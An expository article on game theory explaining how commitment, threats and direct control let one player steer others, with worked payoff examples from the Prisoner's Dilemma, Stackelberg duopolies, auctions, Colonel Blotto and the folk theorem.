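# Commitment and control in games: when one player can dictate the strategies of others, and whether that power can lower collective payoffs

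## What does it mean for one player to control another?

One player controls another when it can make the other follow a strategy it has picked for them. Most models in game theory don't allow this, and each player makes its own choice. Where control is possible, the controlling player may commit to an irreversible first move, threaten to punish anyone who deviates, or act on the others' behaviour directly. Whether this power helps or harms the group, and whether it even helps the player that holds it, depends on the game and on how the control works.

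A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Players don't have to be able to think, so firms, computer programs and bacteria all qualify, as long as they can behave in more than one way and the result affects something like their profit or growth rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a strategy as a complete set of instructions for every point at which the player could have to act, including points that are never reached. Those points matter for threats, because a player whose threat works never has to carry it out.

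### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has two players with two moves each. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and the prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a lesser charge. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the accomplice, not the police) and confession "defecting". The payoffs below are the ones Press and Dyson (2012) call conventional in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

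| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the most, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best reply either way, and the same is true for Column, so both defect. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for every player than another outcome. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

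### Commitments, threats and direct control

The controller is the player whose commitment, threat or manipulation determines what others do. A commitment is a binding choice of strategy that the others observe before they act. The player who makes it is the leader, and the follower then chooses its best reply. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage with a different small game:

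| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When the two players move at the same time, Up is better than Down for Row whatever Column does. Column can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If Row can commit to Down, Column's best reply becomes Right, and the payoffs become 2 for Row and 1 for Column. Row gains by committing to a move it would otherwise never make, and in this game Column loses nothing. Merely announcing Down would not work, because if Column played Right, Row would rather play Up and get 3. Column would therefore ignore the announcement and play Left.

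Generals have long known that they can influence what others do by removing their own means of retreat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs. His soldiers then had no better option than to fight. The Aztecs took the fire as a sign that he had good reason to expect victory, and withdrew. The story is partly legend, but the reasoning behind the tactic is sound.

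In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of commitment doesn't change the outcome. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees the move. If Row cooperates, Column defects to get 5 instead of 3, and Row gets 0. If Row defects, Column also defects, and Row gets 1. Row therefore defects, as it would without commitment. A leader can influence a follower only if the follower's best reply depends on the leader's move, and Column's best reply is always to defect. More elaborate commitments can overcome this limit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites Tennenholtz's solution to the dilemma, in which the players submit computer programs instead of moves.

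Threats work only if the game continues. If the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, Row can cooperate until Column defects once, and then defect for good. Column gains 2 in the round when it defects (5 instead of 3), but in each later round it gets at most 1 instead of 3. Column therefore cooperates unless it cares very little about the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash described this strategy in comments on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. Row's threat changes what Column does without changing the payoffs in the table. Threats can also serve bad ends, because by a result called the folk theorem, they can hold patient players to almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the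 others could force on it.

A threat only influences a player who believes it. In Conitzer's game, Column could vow, before Row commits, to play Left whatever Row does. If Row believes the vow, its best choice is Up, and each player gets 1. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which Row moves first. But the vow isn't credible, because if Row committed to Down, Column would get 0 from Left and 1 from Right. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium whose threats would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. The threat of permanent defection meets this requirement when both players would respond to a defection by defecting forever, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect.

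In direct control, by contrast, one player sets the other's action. Some parasitic worms, for example, make grasshoppers jump into water, where the worms reproduce. In *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, Hafer‐Hahmann (2026) pooled 207 studies of worms that reach their next host when it eats the current one. On average, infected animals' behavior differed by a little under half a standard deviation in the direction likely to make them easier prey. The effect was about 0.7 standard deviations when the worms were mature enough to infect the next host, but there was no clear effect when they were immature and would die if a predator ate the host. Biologists disagree about which of these changes are manipulation and which are side effects of infection. Hafer‐Hahmann counted any change that could plausibly help the parasite spread, so the averages may include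 some side effects.

A follower, or a player under threat, still chooses its own move. The controller only changes which move is best for that player, so the player can still guarantee itself a minimum payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is free to defect always gets at least 1, whatever the other player commits to or threatens. Direct control removes this guarantee, because a controller that can set both moves will defect and make the other player cooperate, getting 5 and leaving the other with 0.

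When the controlled player is a parasite's host, the individual has no choice, but its descendants can evolve some resistance. Hafer‐Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, studied this in copepods, tiny crustaceans that carry a tapeworm. The worm makes a copepod sluggish until the worm is ready to infect a fish, and restless afterwards. The sluggish phase lowers the copepod's risk of being eaten, so manipulation does not always harm the host immediately. She bred one line from the males whose behaviour the worm had changed least and another from those it had changed most. After three generations, the worm changed behaviour less in the first line than in the second. At least part of this difference came from a shift in the copepods' general level of activity, and she concluded that hosts can evolve resistance only slowly and imperfectly.

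### What counts as a lower collective payoff

These forms of control produce different payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under unconditional commitment, each player gets 1, so the total payoff (the sum of the payoffs of a stated group of players) is 2. The threat of permanent defection can get each player 3 in every round, for a total of 6 per round. Direct control gives the controller 5 and the other player 0, for a total of 5.

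Has the direct controller lowered the collective payoff, then? The same outcome gives opposite answers depending on where the comparison starts:

| Change in payoffs | Controller | Controlled player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mutual defection (1, 1) to (5, 0) | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| From mutual cooperation (3, 3) to (5, 0) | +2 | −3 | −1 |

"Lower collective payoffs" can mean at least three things: a lower sum, an outcome that is worse for everyone, or a loss to the controlled player alone. These meanings lead to different conclusions here. Compared with mutual defection, the controlled player is worse off but the sum is higher. Compared with mutual cooperation, the sum is lower but the controller is better off, so the outcome is not worse for everyone. Harm to everyone is the strictest standard because it implies the other two, while neither of them implies that the controller is worse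 off.

Using the sum also requires stronger assumptions about the payoffs than the other measures do. In the simplest version of the dilemma, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, payoffs only rank the outcomes from best to worst for each player. Replacing the 5 with 100 changes neither the rankings nor the equilibrium, but the lopsided outcome then totals 100, against 6 for mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson therefore add the condition that two cooperators together get more than a defector and a cooperator do. The conventional values meet it (6 against 5). Even so, adding payoffs makes sense only if a unit means the same for both players, which is a fair assumption for money in a laboratory experiment but a doubtful one for satisfaction.

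A claim that control harms "the group" is incomplete unless it specifies who belongs to the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual silence is the best joint result for the two prisoners but a poor one for the prosecutor, who loses two convictions.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. One natural baseline is the uncontrolled equilibrium, where every player plays its best reply. Another is the best feasible outcome, the most the players could get by coordinating perfectly. Direct control in the Prisoner's Dilemma yields a total above the equilibrium's 2 but below the feasible 6. Thomas Hobbes's argument for absolute government relies on a similar comparison. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes did not think tyranny desirable in itself, but thought it a lesser evil than the war of all against all that would result if no authority could punish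 cheats. Two people who agree on all the facts can reach opposite verdicts on a tyrant if one compares him with anarchy and the other with free cooperation. The equilibrium is the baseline for deciding whether to remove the control, provided nothing else about the game would change. The best feasible outcome shows how much a better arrangement could still add.

The outcome without control is sometimes uncertain, because a game can have several equilibria. In one such game, two players each choose between a good option and a poor one. They get 10 each if both choose the good option, 1 each if both choose the poor one, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. A leader who commits to the good option secures 10 for each player. This raises the total payoff by 18 if the players would otherwise have settled on the poor option, and by nothing if they would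 have chosen the good one anyway.

### Why would control ever hurt the controller?

It is easy to explain how control could hurt the controlled player or the group. It is much harder to explain how it could hurt the controller, who could always dictate what would have happened anyway. Conitzer makes this argument for commitment. A leader can commit to its part in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. The follower's part is still a best reply, so the leader can get the same payoff as it would without the power to commit. A sensible leader would make a different commitment only if it gave a higher payoff.

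The argument needs some care with ties, because a follower with several equally good replies may pick one that is bad for the leader. Often the leader can adjust its strategy slightly to make the follower prefer a different reply. Where it can't, its payoff may fall anywhere within a range, but Conitzer cites a proof that this range is more favourable than the corresponding range for Nash equilibria. The argument also requires that the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, one that chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to rock will lose to paper, but one who commits to playing each move a third of the time is no worse off for committing.

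The same reasoning seems to apply to the other forms of control. A player who can make a threat can choose not to, and a controller who sets another player's actions can set them to whatever that player would have done anyway. So if a controller ends up worse off, one of the argument's assumptions must have failed. Perhaps the controller did not choose with the final result in mind, or other players had the same power. *Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade* (Kallus, Miller and Libby, 2017) presents a model in which a cell type that dictates its partner's production ends up growing more slowly than it would have without any control.

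## Who gains and who loses when one player commits first?

When one player commits before the other moves, economists call it Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published his account of it in 1934. Comparing the result with simultaneous play of the same game shows who gains and who loses.

As the previous section explained, the leader should do at least as well as under simultaneous play. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a stronger result for two-player games with finitely many moves. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player which move to make. Neither player can gain by ignoring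 the advice if the other follows it. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium, but a mediator can often achieve outcomes that independent players can't, so the comparison with correlated equilibria is more demanding.

The proof shows that the leader can do without the mediator. When the mediator tells the follower to play a particular move, say Right, the leader's own moves follow certain probabilities. Right must be a best reply to those probabilities, or the follower would ignore the advice. The leader's payoff with the mediator is an average over the moves the mediator might advise, so for at least one of them the leader's payoff is no lower than that average. The leader can commit to the probabilities that go with that advice. The advised move is then a best reply, and when the follower plays it, the leader gets at least as much as with the mediator.

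When several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader can still face a range of possible payoffs, but von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that this range shrinks to a single number in all but exceptional games. A more serious limit is that the result no longer holds with three or more players. It also depends on the players moving only once. For games with several stages, Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, gives one example in which commitment has an unbounded advantage over correlation and another in which the reverse is true.

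There is no matching theorem for the follower. In the proof, the follower's payoffs matter only because they determine which replies the leader can bring about, and the leader has no reason to pick a strategy that leaves the follower better off. The follower can count only on its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player replies as well as possible. The theorem also doesn't determine how the total payoff changes.

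### A game in which the total can rise or fall

A small change to Conitzer's example from the previous section shows how much the effect on the total can vary. Column's payoff in the top-left cell, which was 1, becomes a positive number K:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, K | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the players still end up at Up and Left, which now gives Row 1 and Column K.

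We can find Row's best commitment with a method that Conitzer describes. For each of Column's possible replies, we find Row's best strategy among those that make Column willing to choose that reply, and then we compare the results. If Row commits to playing Down with probability p and Up otherwise, Column gets K(1 − p) on average from Left and p from Right.

Column prefers Left as long as p is below K/(1 + K). If Row wants Column to play Left, it does best by never playing Down, which gives it the same 1 as before. Column becomes willing to play Right once p reaches K/(1 + K). Row's payoff is then 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, which falls as p rises, so Row chooses p = K/(1 + K). This gives Row 3 − K/(1 + K) and Column K/(1 + K).

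At exactly this probability, Column is indifferent between its two moves, and the usual convention is that it picks the one Row prefers. Row does almost as well without this convention. In the K = 1 example in *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013), Row can play Down 51% of the time instead of 50%. Column then strictly prefers Right, and Row gets 2.49 instead of 2.5.

The total payoff under commitment is always 3, because the payoffs in each cell of the right-hand column add up to 3. Without commitment it is 1 + K. Commitment therefore raises the total when K is less than 2 and lowers it when K is more than 2.

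| K | No commitment (Row, Column) | Best mixed commitment | Commitment to Down | Total without → with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2.67, 0.33 | 2, 1 | 1.5 → 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 2 → 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2.33, 0.67 | 2, 1 | 3 → 3 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 2.2, 0.8 | 2, 1 | 5 → 3 |

Row's best commitment always benefits Row and harms Column. With K = 4, Row gains 1.2 and Column loses 3.2. Row's incentive to commit hardly depends on how much Column loses, since Row's gain stays between 1 and 2 however large K becomes. When K is below 2, Row gains more than Column loses, so a payment from Row could in principle leave both better off than they were without the commitment. When K is above 2, no payment could do that, because the players had already reached the highest total payoff the game allows.

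If Row can commit only to a definite move, it chooses Down, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. The total is again 3, and when K is below 1, Column does better than it would without any commitment. With the mixed commitment, Row takes a further 1/(1 + K) from Column without raising the total. This leaves Column with its minmax payoff, so no threat by Row could have left it with less.

Randomising helps Row only if Column knows the probabilities but doesn't know which move has come up. If Row tossed a coin and then publicly committed to the result, Column would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. Row would get 1 or 2, so could never average more than 2.

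Security agencies use the same combination of known odds and hidden outcomes. According to Letchford, Los Angeles International Airport began using a leader-follower program in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began assigning marshals to flights this way in 2009. An attacker who watches the airport for weeks may learn how often each road has a checkpoint, but not which road will have one tomorrow. The patrols are meant to make the attacker, who is the follower, worse off, and hardly anyone would judge them by the sum of both sides' payoffs.

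Commitment may not change what the defender does. Conitzer cites a proof that in a broad class of these security games, every optimal commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium strategy under simultaneous play. The defender can then use the same patrols whether or not the attacker has been watching.

### Two firms and their customers

Economists usually introduce leadership with two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 minus the firms' combined output, and production costs nothing. If one firm produces q, the other earns y(1 − q − y) by producing y. Its best reply, the y that maximizes this profit, is (1 − q)/2. When both firms choose at the same time, each produces 1/3, the only quantity that is a best reply to itself.

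If one firm commits first to a quantity q, it knows that the follower will produce (1 − q)/2. The price is then (1 − q)/2, and the leader's profit is q(1 − q)/2. The leader's best quantity is 1/2, and the follower produces 1/4. The commitment must be binding, because once the follower has settled on 1/4, the leader would earn more by cutting its output to 3/8, and a follower who expected that cut would produce more.

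Buyers benefit from the lower price. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they pay, is half the square of total output in this market.

| | Simultaneous play | One firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| Output (leader, follower) | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| Price | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Leader's profit | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/8 (0.125) |
| Follower's profit | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Joint profit | 2/9 (0.222) | 3/16 (0.188) |
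| Buyers' surplus | 2/9 (0.222) | 9/32 (0.281) |
| Total surplus | 4/9 (0.444) | 15/32 (0.469) |

Leadership lowers the two firms' joint profit by about 16% but raises total surplus, which includes the buyers' gains, by about 5%. Whether it harms the group therefore depends on whether the group includes the buyers. The same is true when the baseline is the best feasible outcome. The firms would earn the most together, 1/4, by restricting combined output to 1/2, and leadership moves them further from that, whereas total surplus is highest, at 1/2, when the price falls to zero, and leadership moves the market closer to that.

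An auction can have the opposite effect: the leader and a follower both gain, and an outsider loses. Xu and Ligett, in *Commitment in first-price auctions*, study auctions where the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. One bidder publicly commits to a bidding strategy, possibly a random one, before the others bid, and all the bidders know what the item is worth to each of them. As long as the leader values the item more than the second-keenest follower does, the leader and the keenest follower both gain by the same amount.

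The money that the committed bidder and its rival gain must come from the seller. Bids only move money from the winner to the seller, so everyone's payoffs add up to the item's value to the winner. Under simultaneous bidding, the bidder who values the item most normally wins already, so commitment can't raise that total.

### How much is commitment worth?

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) defined three measures of the leader's advantage: the benefit of committing to a definite move, the benefit of committing to a mixed strategy, and how much better the mixed strategy is than the definite move. They worked out how large these can become in several classes of games, and their average size in randomly drawn games. In the game above with K = 1, committing to Down doubles Row's payoff, and the best mixed commitment multiplies it by 2.5, so the mixed strategy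 is worth 1.25 times as much as the definite move.

Such ratios can be very large. If Row got 0.01 instead of 1 in the top-left cell, Up would still be its better move under simultaneous play, and committing to Down would raise its payoff 200-fold, from 0.01 to 2. But the ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to each of Row's payoffs doesn't change how anyone should play, but it reduces the ratio from 200 to about 1.2. The difference between the two payoffs, which is 1.99 in both cases, is a safer measure of Row's gain.

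In other games, commitment has no value. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed commitment gives the leader the same payoff as simultaneous play. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, studied a sender with private information who tries to influence a receiver. They found that, apart from exceptional cases, the sender gains nothing from being able to commit to a reporting policy exactly when its best policy involves no randomness. So if a school benefits from committing to a grading policy, it must want to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students of the same ability.

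The value of commitment, and its effect on the follower, can depend on the leader's resources. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares one player committing first with simultaneous play when two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Each player gets a share of every battlefield equal to its share of the spending there. In the paper's main example, the leader values the first battlefield at 1 and the second at 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower's budget is 1.

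| Leader's budget | Leader's payoff (simultaneous → leading) | Follower's payoff (simultaneous → following) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.161 → 2.458 | 1.223 → 1.079 |
| 2 | 4.889 → 4.915 | 0.611 → 0.657 |

The poorer leader raises its spending on the first battlefield, which it cares less about, from 0.025 to 0.136. This draws the follower's money there to defend its share and away from the second battlefield, where the leader has most to win. The richer leader instead cuts its spending on the first battlefield from 0.667 to 0.543. The follower cares most about that battlefield, so both players gain. At one budget between these two, the leader's best commitment is the same as its equilibrium strategy under simultaneous play, so moving first makes no difference.

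The total rises in both rows of the table, even though the follower loses in the first. The leader counts heavily in this total because it has 6 units of value at stake, against the follower's 1.5. If each player's payoff were measured as a share of the most it could win, the poorer leader would gain about 5 percentage points and the follower would lose about 10.

Liu and colleagues also show that a rich leader can't gain much by moving first. Even under simultaneous play, a player can divide its budget in the same proportions as its opponent and win a share of every battlefield equal to its share of the combined budgets. A leader with twice its opponent's budget can already secure two-thirds of everything it values this way, so commitment can multiply its payoff by at most 1.5. As the leader's budget shrinks toward zero, that factor can grow without limit.

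### When a leader can commit only partly

Few real commitments fix an action exactly. A drug company with a temporary monopoly can build a large factory before its rivals arrive, which affects how much it produces later but doesn't determine it. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, model such partial commitment in two steps. The leader first picks one set of actions from a fixed list of sets. Then both players act at the same time, with the leader restricted to the set it picked. The model includes ordinary leadership as the case where every set on the list contains a single action, and simultaneous play as the case where the only set on the list contains all the leader's actions.

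Partial commitment can make a leader more aggressive than full commitment. Suppose the leading firm in the duopoly above can commit only to producing "less than 0.6" or "at least 0.6". If it picks the lower range, both firms produce 1/3 and it earns 0.111. If it picks the upper range, it will want to produce as little as that range allows, so the follower expects 0.6 and produces 0.2. The price falls to 0.2 and the leader earns 0.12, so it chooses the upper range, though it would rather commit to 0.5 if it could. Compared with full commitment, joint profit falls to 0.16, while total surplus, including buyers' surplus, rises to 0.48.

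A regulator could produce the same result by controlling information. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, under a suitable equilibrium condition, the outcome is the same whether the leader commits to a range of actions or the follower learns only the range in which the leader's action lies. If the leader chose its output first and the follower learned only whether it was at least 0.6, the two firms could produce the same quantities as when the leader commits to a range.

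In this example the leader still earns more than under simultaneous play. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that when the sets are intervals that don't overlap, the leader always gets at least its lowest simultaneous-move payoff. With other lists of sets, it can get less.

They demonstrate this with a duopoly in which each firm's unit cost falls as it produces more. Under simultaneous play, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. When one firm leads, it must first limit itself to either a middle range of outputs, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, or all other outputs, including 5/11. The second option can leave the leader worse off than simultaneous play, though it looks safer, because the result depends on what the follower expects. If the follower expects the leader to produce 1/8, the follower will produce about 0.73. The leader's ideal output would then be about 0.23, which lies in the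 range it has given up. Its best remaining output is 1/8, as the follower expected, and it earns only about 0.024.

A leader who foresees this picks the middle range, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081, roughly a third less than under simultaneous play. The follower's profit rises from 0.124 to 0.185, so the firms' joint profit increases. In another equilibrium, the follower expects 5/11 after the second option, so the leader chooses that option and earns 0.124, as under simultaneous play.

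Expectations matter this much only when each firm reacts strongly to the other's output. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, in games with a single simultaneous equilibrium and a few other regular features, a product of the two firms' best-reply slopes above 1/2 is sufficient for some list of sets to push the leader below its simultaneous payoff. With falling unit costs, each firm cuts its output by 5/6 of a unit for every extra unit it expects from the other, so the product is about 0.69. In the duopoly without costs, the product is 1/4, and their full characterisation implies that no list of sets can leave the leader with less than 1/9.

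Partial commitment can also reduce the two players' total payoff as well as the leader's own. In another of their examples, two firms choose locations on a line from 0 to 1. Each wants to be near the other, and each loses something by leaving the middle of the line and three times as much if the other firm leaves it. Under simultaneous play, each firm gets 0.5 in every equilibrium, for a total of 1. Suppose the leader must rule out either the top quarter of the line or the bottom quarter. If it rules out the top quarter, the follower may expect it to go as far up as it still can, to 3/4, and will then locate at 1. With the follower at 1, the leader wants to be as far up as possible, so the expectation is correct. The leader gets about 0.34 and the follower about 0.53, for a total of about 0.88. Ruling out the bottom quarter can lead to the same result at the other end of the line.

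The argument that a leader can always reproduce the simultaneous outcome fails in these cases because the leader can't decline to commit and can't commit to a single action. If the list included the option of giving up nothing, the leader could be sure of at least its lowest simultaneous-move payoff. The losses also depend on unfavourable expectations. If the follower always expected the equilibrium best for the leader, the leader would get at least its highest simultaneous-move payoff.

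## How do threats let one player steer a repeated game?

A threat about later rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation the other player's best choice, though committing first doesn't help a player when there is only one round.

How well a threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Game theorists measure this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later. δ can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, so a player who gets 3 in every round has an average of 3.

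Game theorists call the threat to defect forever after a single defection "grim trigger". Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating averages 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which averages 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support many outcomes besides steady cooperation. A combination of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table, which players can produce by switching between outcomes or by following a random draw that everyone sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 each. The feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

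The folk theorem states that any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minmax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players are patient enough. In the proof in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, everyone plays their part in the chosen outcome until someone deviates, and from then on the others hold that player to its minmax payoff. The deviator gains once and loses in every later round, so a patient player won't deviate.

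The theorem requires that players can see what the others did, and that there is no last round that everyone knows in advance. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing can deter defection in round 100. Both will then defect in that round whatever happens in round 99, so nothing can deter defection in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Making the punishment credible

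This version of the theorem allows threats that nobody would want to carry out, because punishing a player may hurt the punishers more than the target. James Friedman avoided this problem by using only the threat of a permanent return to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, in which everyone is already playing a best reply. That threat works for any outcome that everyone prefers to the one-round equilibrium, but a controller might want an outcome that some players don't prefer. In the duopoly from the previous section, the follower earns 1/16, compared with 1/9 under simultaneous play, so, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, Friedman's result can't establish that repeated play could sustain the leader's outcome.

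They illustrate the difficulty with a game like this one:

| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Hard** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's minmax payoff is 0, since Soft is the best reply to Hard. But a player who punishes with Hard gets −2 while the target gets 0. The punisher would do this only if threatened with a heavier punishment, and whoever had to carry out that punishment would have to be threatened with a heavier one still. Punishments can get heavier only by lasting longer, and players who discount the future care little about distant rounds, so eventually no threat is heavy enough.

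Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players punish each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Suppose the plan is to follow a public draw that selects Soft for both players three-quarters of the time and Hard for both otherwise, which gives each an average of 0.5. A player who is supposed to play Hard can gain 1 by playing Soft. If one round of mutual Hard follows, that player gets −1 in that round instead of an expected 0.5, a loss of 1.5. The player is therefore worse off deviating if δ is above 2/3. The same is true of skipping the punishment, which also gains 1 and leads to another round of mutual Hard.

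With three or more players, there may be no combination of moves that punishes everyone at once. In that case, the others hold a player who deviates to its minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. Each punisher then gets a small bonus in every later round. A player who refuses to punish becomes the next target and loses the bonus. If the players are patient, the permanent bonus outweighs the temporary loss from punishing.

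This requires a way to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where that is impossible. Three players each choose one of two moves, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different moves. But no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Whatever the players' strategies in a given round, at least two of them each choose the same move with probability 1/2 or more. The third can choose that move too and get at least 1/4. If a is the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium, a player who deviates in this way gets at least 1/4 in that round and an average of at least a afterwards. So a must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δa, and therefore at least 1/4. The theorem holds for three or more players as long as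 their payoffs can vary independently enough, and for two players it needs no such condition.

### When players can't see each other's actions

Players often see only results that depend partly on luck. Suppose two business partners can't observe each other's effort, but their projects fail more often when either of them slacks off. If failure looks the same whoever caused it, they can only punish both. Since projects sometimes fail even when both partners work hard, they would repeatedly suffer punishments that neither deserved. If the two kinds of slacking produce different patterns of results, the partners can shift future profit from the more likely culprit to the other, which need not reduce their total profit.

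*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that the folk theorem still holds under conditions of this kind. The main one is that the players have some way of playing in which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public results as a deviation by another. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a set of notes on the paper, gives a rule of thumb for the version in which players threaten to return to a one-round equilibrium. Almost all games qualify if they have at least as many possible public results as any two players have actions between them. Two partners who each choose between working and slacking have four actions between them, so a project that can only succeed or fail has too few possible results to meet this test.

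Large groups need much more information or patience to make threats work. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, studied what happens as the number of players N, the amount of public information K and the discount factor δ change together. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, the players can do no better than if they largely ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds, and monitoring players at random is enough. Roughly, a group twice as large needs twice as much information to keep its threats equally effective.

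### A one-sided demand

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a controller can use these threats to demand that the other player cooperate more often than the controller does. For example, it can require the other player to always cooperate while it defects in a share f of the rounds, and threaten to defect forever if the other player ever defects. A public draw before each round determines whether the controller will defect.

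The victim gets 3 when the controller cooperates and 0 in the fraction f of rounds when the controller defects, for an average of 3(1 − f). If the victim refuses, it can get 1 per round by defecting, so a patient enough victim accepts any f below 2/3. The controller averages 3(1 − f) + 5f, or 3 + 2f, and their combined average is 6 − f.

The victim must be more patient to accept a larger demand. It is most tempted to defect when the controller is about to cooperate, because defecting then raises its payoff by 2. But defecting also lowers its payoff by 2 − 3f in every later round, so it accepts the demand only if its discount factor δ is at least 2/(4 − 3f).

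| Share of rounds in which the controller defects | Victim's average | Controller's average | Total | Lowest δ at which the victim accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.91 |
| Just under 2/3 | just over 1 | about 4.33 | about 5.33 | close to 1 |

Even the harshest demand leaves both players better off than mutual defection, where their payoffs total 2, though the victim only barely. Relative to full cooperation, the controller gains up to 1.33 and the victim loses up to 2, which lowers the total from 6 to about 5.33.

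The controller must also cooperate when the arrangement requires it, even though it could gain 2 by defecting. The victim can deter this by threatening to defect forever in return, so the arrangement depends on threats from both players.

### Why the theorem doesn't pick a winner

The folk theorem shows that this outcome can be an equilibrium, but not that the controller can bring it about. If the victim made the same demand of the controller, the resulting outcome would also be an equilibrium, with the payoffs reversed. Full cooperation, permanent defection and many outcomes in between would be equilibria too, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach.

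Even finding an equilibrium can be difficult. For two players, Michael Littman and Peter Stone used the theorem's threats to design a fast algorithm that finds one. But in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008), Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved that finding one for a repeated game with three players is as hard as finding one for a single-round game with two. That problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. One obstacle is working out the punishments. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) explains that computing minmax payoffs is NP-hard with three or more players, which kept researchers from extending Littman and Stone's method.

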